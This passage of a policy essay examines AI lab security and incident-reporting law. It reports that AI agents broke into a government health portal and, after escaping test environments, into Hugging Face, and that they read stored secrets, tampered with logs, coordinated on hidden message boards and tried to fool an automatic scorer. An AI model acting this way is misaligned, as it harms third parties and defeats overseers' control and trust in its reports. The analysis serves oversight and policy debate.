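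The critical-infrastructure rule has been delayed several times. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 and gave CISA until October 2025 to write the details. CISA moved that date to May 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A funding lapse then delayed its meetings with industry, and Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) gave September as the new target. In September, Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) said the rule could still be published that month. The 72-hour reporting duty binds no one until the final rule takes effect. The law covers companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, but whether it covers a particular AI developer depends on how CISA defines the final categories.

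SB 53, written for frontier developers, sets a 15-day deadline for reporting an incident. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) counts the 15 days from discovery, whereas the Assembly committee's analysis of the bill said within 15 days "of the incident". The difference matters when a company takes months to notice an incident, because a deadline counted from the incident itself may pass before anyone knows there is anything to report.

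The law also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk, which the committee describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so California would not require a report if a spy copied a developer's best model and nobody was hurt. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

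New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) contrasts the act's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days. New York's rule may be less strict than this comparison suggests, because the 72 hours begin only once the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, according to the governor's memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

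Suppose an engineer finds that an unreleased model has escaped its test environment and someone has been hurt. If that counts as discovery, the company must report to California within 15 days. New York's three-day deadline starts only when the company determines that the event meets the state's definition, so if its lawyers take more than 12 days to decide, the New York report can arrive after the California one. This gives companies an incentive to deliberate slowly, unless regulators also limit how long they may take.

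### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. When the website blocked access to some information, the agent found a way round the block and opened non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government found evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

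The slow response was more serious. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during a review of its models' misbehaviour begun after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. It told the government on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the whole gap as 84 days, counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI took 54 of those days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell the government.

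OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, because the review covered billions of training and test runs, and reporting every odd result would have swamped the recipients with false alarms. But OpenAI could have sent a short provisional warning in August and the details later. The weakness in the portal was still there when Australian staff confirmed it in mid-September, so anyone else who found it during those 30 days could have used it too.

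According to documents released to the Australian parliament in November and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI then emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, collects security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Nobody opened the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told Australia's signals intelligence agency the same day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

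That email was close to normal by the standards of software development. Researchers who find a flaw in a website write to such an address and describe the "vulnerability" so that the recipient can fix it. But OpenAI was reporting an intrusion, because its own agent had exploited the flaw on a government system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the method of notification unacceptable. His objection was reasonable, since a phone call to a senior official would have made clear at once what had happened.

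The Australian government's systems had also failed to detect the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Albanese promised the investigation would examine why. A rule requiring victims to report within 72 hours would not have helped here, because the government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI.

A government taskforce is also considering whether OpenAI committed a crime. Such an inquiry may be justified, but companies that expect a prompt report to lead to charges have a reason to keep validating the facts for as long as they can before reporting. A penalty for late reporting, on top of any penalty for the breach, would give them a reason to report sooner.

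### Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion much faster, although it had missed earlier signs of trouble. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team first saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages on an improvised board. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using for this. Security staff opened an incident the next day and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours later. Cybersecurity tests then resumed. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. By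 8 July the agents were online again, with a new message board.

The responders quickly restored the service and closed the weakness they knew about, as good software engineers would after an outage, but they did so without diagnosing the problem. The rebuild also cleared the message board, from which they could have learned that the outage was a symptom of a larger problem. An investigator who wanted to assess the damage first would have kept the service offline while she found out what the agents had been doing, and researchers would have had to wait for their results.

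The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it that week and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, before it knew which AI model the attacker had used or whether any customer data was affected. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The company had already closed the weaknesses, cancelled the stolen credentials and notified law enforcement. Commercial AI models had unexpectedly refused to analyse the records of the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

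OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The hours after the alert show how little time responders have to contain an intrusion by a group of AI agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets, including security credentials, and gained control of machines outside their test environment. OpenAI also had trouble keeping track of its own models, even though it acted quickly. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models most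 responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version.

### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its detailed report on 26 August, alongside one from outside researchers. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by three people from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including the agents' written reasoning. The report states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the researchers' conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

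This is remarkably open by the standards of classified damage assessments. Outsiders also learned something from it that OpenAI's first announcements could not have included. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers to their test, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Press accounts had described the agents as hunting for the answers, but hiding only the answers would have left much of the motive in place.

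But OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. That excluded the most useful question for incident response: why a warning in late May did not reach the people handling an outage in early July. OpenAI's own account refers to "an internal team" and the leaders responsible without naming them, as is normal in a blameless review. It also does not explain why the warning did not get through, which matters more. The team may have had nobody to tell, or may have told someone who did not understand the warning's importance, and each problem would need a different remedy. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its procedures.

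Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company admitted it could have responded sooner to early signals. Its planned remedy, which borrows from the government tradition, is to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must then take part, and who may decide to stop a model or notify an affected party.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR called on companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse the training data, which would give them access to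 some of the material that need-to-know rules are supposed to protect. A company could reduce that risk by having them work on its premises, as OpenAI did.

### What a 72-hour rule would have changed

A reporting deadline shortens the time a company takes to report a breach after discovering it, but doesn't directly shorten the time it takes to discover one. The table is based on a hypothetical rule that applied to all three OpenAI cases, with the deadline counted from discovery.

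| Case | From the event to OpenAI's discovery | From discovery to telling others | Time a 72-hour rule would have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 breach | Not public | The authorities were not told at the time; the public learned about 15 months after the staff | The authorities would have known by April 2023 at the latest |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 30 days | 27 days |
| Hugging Face | Nine days from the start of the main intrusion | Hugging Face the same day, the public a day later | None |

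The rule would have made the largest difference in 2023, when OpenAI knew about the breach and decided not to report it. In the Medicare case, it would have brought the email forward to about 14 August, compared with about 26 August under California's 15-day limit. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI met the deadline with plenty of time to spare.

None of the four American rules would clearly have required the Medicare email, however. The Pentagon clause and the infrastructure law are aimed at organisations whose own systems or information are affected, but OpenAI's agent had broken into somebody else's. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are aimed at developers, but their reports go to state officials in California and New York, and nobody died or was injured in the Medicare breach. SB 53 more plausibly covers the Hugging Face case, because the agents tampered with the logs of their own actions. Lawyers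 could still argue over whether that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and whether a hacking test counts as one designed to provoke deception. These laws leave a gap for incidents in which the developer is neither the victim nor a deliberate attacker, which hardly existed when legislators wrote them.

A 72-hour reporting rule inside OpenAI might have helped more. If it had required the team that saw agents online on 26 May to tell the head of security, the report would have arrived by 29 May, 43 days before the main intrusion began. The report might still have seemed unimportant, but the people who handled the July outage would have had a reason to suspect the agents' behaviour before they restored the service.

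Other measures are needed to prevent delays like the 54 days in which nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach. The company had the records all along, much as Google had logs of Linwei Ding's uploads, and found the breach once it started looking. Reporting deadlines may even make such delays worse if a company would rather not discover what it must report. A duty to monitor would remove the temptation not to look, though regulators would have to check that somebody reads the alerts.

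### Secrecy or early warning

Investigators have good reasons to keep quiet at first. An intruder who learns that the defenders have noticed may destroy evidence or hurry to take what he came for. If the company describes a weakness before fixing it, other attackers can use it. Government investigators sometimes leave an intruder alone to learn who he is and what else he has reached. An accusation can also do lasting harm, and early accounts are often wrong; the case against Alfozan looked quite different after six weeks.

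The argument for early warning is that other people may be in danger now. Once warned, they can change their passwords, search their own records for the same intruder or disconnect a faulty tool. They may also know something that the investigators don't.

Hugging Face's experience supports warning others early about a breach. When OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, they already knew from the public notice that the company had been breached. The two companies compared evidence and found the same credentials and the same outside account in both investigations. OpenAI and Hugging Face might have made the connection anyway, since the credentials pointed to Hugging Face, but the notice gave them a head start even though it was incomplete and did not name the attacker.

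Most reasons for keeping a breach secret apply much less to a private message to the victim than to a public announcement. OpenAI privately reported some of the flaws behind the July incident to JFrog, the company whose software its agents had exploited, and helped test the repairs. There are exceptions, for instance when the culprit may be on the victim's own staff, but none applied to the Medicare portal. The intruder was an agent under OpenAI's control, so nobody could have tipped it off, and a private warning would have let Services Australia fix the weakness sooner.

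The case for delaying the public announcement was better. The agency needed a few days to confirm the weakness and check that nobody else had used it. Albanese announced the breach two weeks after the email arrived. The released documents show that government staff worried in the meantime that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. They may have wanted to keep the investigation orderly or to avoid embarrassment, and secrecy helps equally with both.

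Confidential reporting to an authority lets a company be frank without alerting the attacker or its competitors, but it warns other companies only if the authority passes the information on. In California, the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and the versions that legislators receive may omit trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). Officials may share reports with the federal government, but the public gets an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. An annual summary can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but it comes too late for a company that needs to change its passwords immediately.

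## Would government practice protect AI systems better?

A prompt report limits the harm from one breach but does not prevent the next. People who want AI companies to adopt government security practice are mostly after prevention, and their argument needs five things to be true:

1. Foreign states will try to steal or sabotage frontier AI.
2. The companies' present security would not stop them.
3. That security falls short because of the companies' culture.
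4. Government practice does better against the same attackers.
5. Companies can adopt it without losing more than it saves.

Someone can believe that the spies are coming and the companies are unready, and still think government practice is the wrong remedy.

### Will states try?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose memo had warned OpenAI's board about foreign spies, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expects AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency in the world within a few years. To show what such agencies can do, he lists publicly known attacks in which hackers broke into iPhones using only the phone number, slipped malicious code into software updates, and infiltrated an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection.

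Aschenbrenner thinks such agencies would gain little from an old model's weights without the methods used to build it. For now he considers the algorithmic insights more valuable, and estimates that they could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. He most fears the later theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. A state that copied such a model could use it immediately and catch up, even from far behind.

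*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the AI security firm Gladstone AI, describes a scenario in which sabotage follows theft. China notices that an American laboratory is close to a breakthrough, copies what it needs, quietly damages the laboratory's remaining work and has its own companies complete the breakthrough. Several national security professionals thought this quite possible, though nobody has reported seeing it happen.

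States do spy on technology companies. According to a federal inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023 and read the email of the American commerce secretary and the ambassador in Beijing. The evidence that states spy on AI laboratories is weaker than it was. Aschenbrenner and Gladstone both cited Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, but a judge has since thrown out Ding's espionage convictions. Prosecutors in the case of the recorder at OpenAI say they know of no espionage there either.

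In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, although he doubted that the Chinese government was yet making its most extreme efforts. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because a competent thief can copy information without removing the original or revealing the theft. Aschenbrenner expects the defences for model weights to take years to build, so a developer that waits for the first confirmed theft before starting will be years too late.

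### What a hundred interviews can show

In Gladstone's report, Harris and Harris write that all the frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that agents of the Chinese Communist Party are already inside. They spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, laboratory researchers and executives, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In their earlier research, laboratory insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

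Interviews like these are good evidence about working conditions. A researcher knows whether her colleagues discuss secrets at parties, whether anyone checked her background and what happened to the last person who complained. If several people independently describe the same habit, it is probably real. Some of them would never have spoken without anonymity. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

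The same interviews are poor evidence that a foreign state has the weights. People who train models don't normally see the network records that could establish a theft, and may be repeating what colleagues believe. The total of 100 people doesn't help much, because it includes lawyers and builders who would have no way of knowing about a theft. Readers also can't check whether two anonymous sources are independent. One interviewee described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", which is almost the title of Aschenbrenner's memo, so the joke and the memo may be one worry counted twice. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to investigators.

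Better evidence comes from people who broke in and disclosed it. Besides the intrusions by Hacktron and Cathedral, independent researchers found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a September 2026 New York Times story published by DT Next. Other flaws would have exposed the company's code and its users' chats. The researchers say OpenAI initially disregarded them, while OpenAI says it acted on the flaws immediately. A state with a hundred specialists could presumably do at least as much as a few researchers. However, none of these break-ins is known to have reached model weights.

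When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it excluded from their scope state programmes that target the company specifically. It has since tightened its defences. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default, internal services that verify each other's identity, and fewer accounts with standing access to weights. These measures should make theft harder, but the post gives no results from a test against a state-level attacker.

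So it is reasonable to believe that a top-priority state operation would succeed against the companies today. But no one has published evidence that every laboratory has already lost its secrets.

### Culture or competition

The engineer might run the profiler because nobody taught her to worry about the risk, in which case culture explains the shortfall. But if she and her managers understand the risk and run the tool anyway because a rival will, the explanation is competition.

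Will DePue claims that competition keeps AI leaders from slowing down for security. The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank in Washington, argues that a developer that spends enough to keep out China's best hackers bears the whole cost and may fall behind its rivals, while much of the benefit goes to the American public. Each company therefore buys less security than the country would want, which economists call a market failure, and would do so even if its staff took spies very seriously.

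Some accounts from inside OpenAI fit this explanation. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied, according to DT Next, that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the leaders knew about Chinese spying. He thought they also knew that they wouldn't lose their jobs over bad security but would lose power if they fell behind, though he said this was only a guess.

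But competition can't be the whole explanation. Quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to buy and sell securities, compete intensely and still keep their secrets very well, even though people in the business told Aschenbrenner that they could give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. The difference is who bears the harm from a leak. A trading firm loses its own profits, perhaps within weeks, while an AI developer whose methods reach the Chinese government may see no change in this year's revenue.

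Companies in the same market also differ in their security, so competition alone does not determine how well they protect their systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud providers competing for the same customers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It blamed a corporate culture that gave low priority to security investment and rigorous risk management. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit, similarly called the summer's incidents "in some sense" an OpenAI problem, though he thought its rivals were not much better.

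The companies changed course in 2026, which suggests that both causes can be changed. Anthropic revealed on 31 August that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in an effort that began in early April. It paused most new features, and some researchers moved from training models to working on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. OpenAI reportedly reassigned production engineers in August.

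This makes DePue's claim look too strong. Anthropic gave up months of product work in the middle of a race, and by its own account did so before any of the July incidents. But it acted largely because of dangers to itself. Its Mythos model had become worth stealing, and its staff were using more autonomous agents than the old monitoring could handle. OpenAI acted after its own agents had attacked other companies and drawn senators' attention. Both cases fit the trading-firm pattern, in which a company protects itself well once it bears the losses itself.

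If a company copies the government's badges, compartments and approval forms but nothing changes about who bears the loss, it may drop them one by one as they become expensive. The Institute for Progress therefore proposes tying security to something companies badly want. The government would set aside zones where they could build very large data centres with fast permits and help with power, and in return would require security strong enough to resist a state.

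### The record of secret organisations

Government agencies' public security record is weaker than their experience would suggest. They have spent decades defending themselves against foreign intelligence services, which should make them better at it than a company founded in 2015. The record is also biased, because a failure can end up in the newspapers while a secret that nobody stole goes unreported.

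A theft from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which built the agency's hacking tools, is the hardest case for admirers of government practice to explain. An employee copied material from the center in spring 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing it in March 2017. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The investigators couldn't be more exact because the CIA did not monitor what users did on the network. They admitted that if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

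The unit's staff held clearances and worked in secret. The agency had certified and accredited the network, and the task force found that it complied with every requirement in force at the time. Yet users shared administrators' passwords, there were no effective controls on removable drives, and users could access old data indefinitely. Most of the sensitive tools were not compartmented. The task force blamed a culture that too often put "creativity and collaboration" ahead of security, and concluded that the unit had built weapons at the expense of protecting its own systems.

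A defender of government practice can fairly answer that the unit failed because it didn't follow that practice. Compartments and monitoring would have made the theft smaller and easier to notice. There is some support for this in the task force's belief, held with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks never got a folder holding the final versions of all the tools, which was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy.

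This defence is valid but limited, and it considerably weakens the argument for government practice. The CIA had written the rules, yet its own accreditation process passed a network that lacked the measures in question. The unit hurried because its missions were urgent, even without pressure from a commercial rival or a stock-market listing. A company that adopts government practice will get it as overworked people carry it out, which may be very different from what the manual describes. Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote to the director of national intelligence about the CIA's report in 2020, thought the lapses did not appear confined to one part of the intelligence community.

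Individual insiders have also gotten past security at the stricter agencies. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he took the NSA's documents in 2013. So did Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who posted classified files to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Both men maintained computer systems, a job that tends to give access to far more than its holder needs to read. People in Teixeira's unit knew he was breaking the need-to-know rule. The Air Force's inspector general found that they had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job and had not fully reported it.

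The breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handled the government's background investigations, bears directly on proposals to vet AI researchers. Attackers took the details of about 21.5 million people who had undergone background checks, as well as 5.6 million people's fingerprints, SecurityWeek reported. Investigators believe the attackers were based in China. The agency's inspector general had been warning about its systems since at least 2005. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a staff report from the Republican majority, called the breach preventable and accused the agency of misleading the public about the damage. It blamed "culture and leadership, not technology", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*.

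An intelligence service would want the files from background checks when deciding whom to approach. If the government vetted several thousand AI researchers, it would create such a file on each of them.

### The nuclear laboratories

The American nuclear weapons laboratories resemble an AI company more closely than an intelligence agency does, since they depend on talented scientists who expect to talk to one another. In March 1999, after allegations of Chinese espionage, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine the laboratories. The board interviewed more than 100 witnesses in about three months. Its panel said that the Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories, represented the best of American science but had the worst record on secrecy that the panel's members had ever seen (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999).

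The panel said that around the time of the department's founding in 1977, designs for the most advanced nuclear weapons had turned up on publicly accessible library shelves at Los Alamos. Competition among the laboratories for contracts, and among researchers for money and talent, had distracted managers from security. Twenty years later, all the original problems remained. Nextgov's *Report berates DOE lab security* (1999) quotes the panel as saying the computer networks were "riddled with vulnerabilities".

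The department had gone through a major shake-up of security every two or three years for the previous dozen years, and its staff had outlasted all of them. The panel concluded that reorganising offices would probably not be enough, because security depended most on the attitudes of the people who ran the laboratories day to day. The government failed to create a security culture by issuing rules inside its own nuclear programme, which suggests that others would struggle to import one that way.

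But the panel thought good science and good security were compatible. It pointed to the space agency NASA and to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had both developed new technology while keeping a respectable security record. Warhead designs may simply attract more spies than spacecraft do, but NASA and DARPA had clearer lines of responsibility. The panel recommended moving the weapons work into a simpler organisation with its own head.

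The reforms that followed had problems of their own. A commission reviewed all of the department's laboratories and reported in May 2002, as one of its members describes in *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology). According to a summary from the American Physical Society, such a commission found that the department's policies risked both undermining security and damaging science.

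### Microsoft and Google

Large technology companies have a mixed record too. The hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to certify a user's identity. With the key and a second flaw, they could forge credentials for almost any mailbox on the service. They broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but had put this off.

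The State Department's security team detected the thieves with an alarm it had written to watch for unusual access to mailboxes, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The alarm had been wrong before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the team investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June 2023. The alarm relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Microsoft later tested 46 theories of how the thieves had got the key, but it still didn't know the answer when the Cyber Safety Review Board reported nine months later.

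The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the intrusion should never have happened. It suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider holding back new cloud features until security had substantially improved. Anthropic did something similar two years later, though no inquiry had recommended it.

Google is the best example of a technology company that learned from a state attack. In 2009, hackers targeted more than two dozen companies, including Google, in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. Industry researchers have linked the campaign to the group behind the Microsoft intrusion. Like most companies then, Google largely trusted any computer inside its office network, so an intruder who took over one machine could try to break into many others.

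Google spent the following years removing that trust. Under the new design, called BeyondCorp, a computer gets no privileges from being inside the building. Each time an employee opens an internal program, a gateway checks who she is, whether the company manages her computer, whether its software is up to date and whether someone in her position may use that program. An intruder who steals one laptop's connection gets very little from it. Google later required staff to log in with physical security keys as well. In 2018, it said it had confirmed no takeovers of employees' work accounts since the keys became compulsory in early 2017.

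That result comes from Google itself and covers only one kind of attack. The design also did little against Linwei Ding, who was an employee using a company computer. Still, the government has been copying the design. The House committee that investigated the personnel-records breach recommended in 2016 that agencies move toward "zero trust", the general name for this approach, and the White House ordered them to do so in 2022.

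These cases don't show that governments protect secrets better than technology companies. The CIA, the weapons laboratories and Microsoft all failed in much the same way, with managers who put delivery first and nobody in a position to stop them. The victims also tended to learn of the loss from somebody else.

The case for government practice is stronger where it relies on powers that only a state has, such as prosecuting people who leak classified information, searching intelligence files and stationing soldiers at a data centre. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect and rests his case on these powers. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that, even after a private company's crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project would reduce the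 chance to single digits. That is one person's estimate, but it fits RAND's definition of its top security level. The case for existing government security rules is weaker. The Institute for Progress proposes applying several of them to AI data centres, including the strictest FedRAMP level, but warns that they are incomplete against the most sophisticated attackers.

### The argument at Los Alamos

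Strict secrecy also slows research, and people have argued about how much since the atomic bomb project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each scientist to know only what his own task required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director at Los Alamos, thought the problems were too interconnected for that. Under their compromise, fences surrounded the site and censors read the mail, but the senior scientists inside could discuss nearly everything with each other and met for a regular colloquium.

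Richard Feynman's account of his time as a young physicist at Los Alamos supports Oppenheimer. Feynman supervised technicians who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine problems in three months. Feynman liked to tell a good story and may have exaggerated, and the technicians were also getting more practice, so the ninefold improvement isn't a reliable measure of the effect of telling them. But people who know the purpose of their work notice shortcuts that others miss.

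The physicist Leo Szilard consistently wanted to keep fission results from Germany, but not from his own colleagues. *Situational Awareness* recounts that in 1939 and 1940 he was the leading advocate of keeping the research from the Nazis, against colleagues such as Niels Bohr, who insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Aschenbrenner uses the episode to show that scientists can come round to secrecy in time. He doesn't mention that Szilard later became one of the fiercest critics of Groves's compartments, which kept results from other scientists on the project, and blamed them for seriously delaying the bomb.

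Groves had reason to worry, too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, took part freely in the open discussions at Los Alamos and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy of it. Historians disagree about how much time this saved the Soviets, but many estimate a year or two.

An AI company faces the same choice between guarding the laboratory against outsiders and restricting information within it. Guarding only against outsiders disrupts research less, because researchers can still help each other, but it doesn't stop an insider like Klaus Fuchs, the Los Alamos physicist who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

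### Researchers and public scrutiny

Aschenbrenner's list of requirements for state-proof security is a fair guide to how it would affect staff. All researchers would work in the kind of shielded rooms that governments use for classified material. They would face constant monitoring and regular integrity tests, and would have much less freedom to leave. Many could find well-paid work elsewhere, but nobody knows how many would go, since nobody has tried it.

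Foreign researchers make the tradeoff harder to avoid because they may be both a laboratory's greatest security risk and a large part of its advantage. Harris and Harris say that Chinese nationals make up a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier laboratories, and they treat this as a serious insider risk. The 1999 panel, which was a strict judge of security, attributed much of the weapons laboratories' vitality to recruiting from the widest possible pool, including immigrants.

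Security rules that covered fewer people would drive fewer away. Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough. If the figure were 50 in a company of 3,000, the strictest rules would apply to under 2% of staff for each secret, although a laboratory with 20 such secrets might end up restricting hundreds of people.

Secrecy also hides failures from people who could demand repairs. The CIA's task force finished its report in October 2017, but the public first read parts of it in June 2020, when The Washington Times (2020) covered its release. Many passages were still redacted. By contrast, OpenAI's employees took their complaints to reporters within months of the Hugging Face attack, and independent researchers published their findings. If the government had classified the material, those employees could have faced prosecution, and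 the researchers might never have had access to it. The confidential framework for reviewing new models already prevents the public from judging one part of AI security.

### An eight-month lead

A small calculation shows how these drawbacks compare with the benefit. Suppose that American developers are eight months ahead of a foreign rival and that a successful theft would erase the whole lead. Suppose also that the chance of theft is 50% with present security and 10% with government-style security, but that the latter slows research enough to use up *c* months of the lead. The expected lead is 0.5 × 8 = 4 months with present security and 0.9 × (8 − *c*) months with government-style security.

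The two are equal when *c* is about 3.6 months. The developers are better off adopting the security than accepting the risk of theft only if it delays them by less than that.

| Chance of theft before and after | Most the security can cost, with an eight-month lead |
|---|---|
| 50% to 10% | 3.6 months |
| 50% to 30% | 2.3 months |
| 50% to 40% | 1.3 months |
| 20% to 10% | 0.9 months |

Every input is a guess. Nobody has measured the chance of theft under either kind of security, and the 10% comes only from the unnamed expert's estimate. If that expert is right that a private programme would leave theft likely, a company that copied government habits without government help might belong in the third row. The eight months are invented too. Epoch AI's median lead of 49 days for a single model would allow a delay of only about 22 days, but that figure measures how quickly any developer, including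 an American one, overtakes another, so it is a poor guide to the lead over a foreign state.

The calculation favours strict security by assuming that theft erases everything. A thief who got last year's methods, or lacked the chips to use them, would gain less. But the calculation also leaves out sabotage and the risk that terrorists might use a stolen model, both of which would strengthen the case for strict security.

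It also treats every month of lead as equally valuable, which Aschenbrenner would dispute. He argues that a lead of a year or two gives developers time to make powerful AI safe, while a month or two gives them none. Suppose they need at least six months for that work. If security delays them by two months, they have exactly six months of lead left, and their chance of having enough time rises from 50% to 90%. With a three-month delay they have only five left, which is too few even if nobody steals the model.

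Aschenbrenner answers complaints about delay by arguing that 90% of America's research speed is better than handing over everything. He assumes a modest, certain slowdown, certain theft without the security, and security that works. The calculation allows for doubt about whether the theft would happen and whether the security would work, and it still gives him some support. If security slows research by 10%, developers lose a tenth of a month's progress every month, so the loss takes about three years to reach the 3.6 months. If it slows research by 25%, the loss takes about 14 months to reach that point.

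The only recent figures on the burden of tighter security come from measures aimed mainly at containing models, not at stopping spies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release. It estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August.

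Two weeks would use up about an eighth of the 3.6 months, and stronger isolation of the training machines should hinder a thief as well as a runaway model. Much of that work, such as closing a network to outside traffic, also has to be done only once. Compartments among researchers are a burden for as long as they last. A developer that needs them should probably begin with the few insights that would help a rival most, and let its other researchers keep talking to each other.

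## What has been tried to join the two

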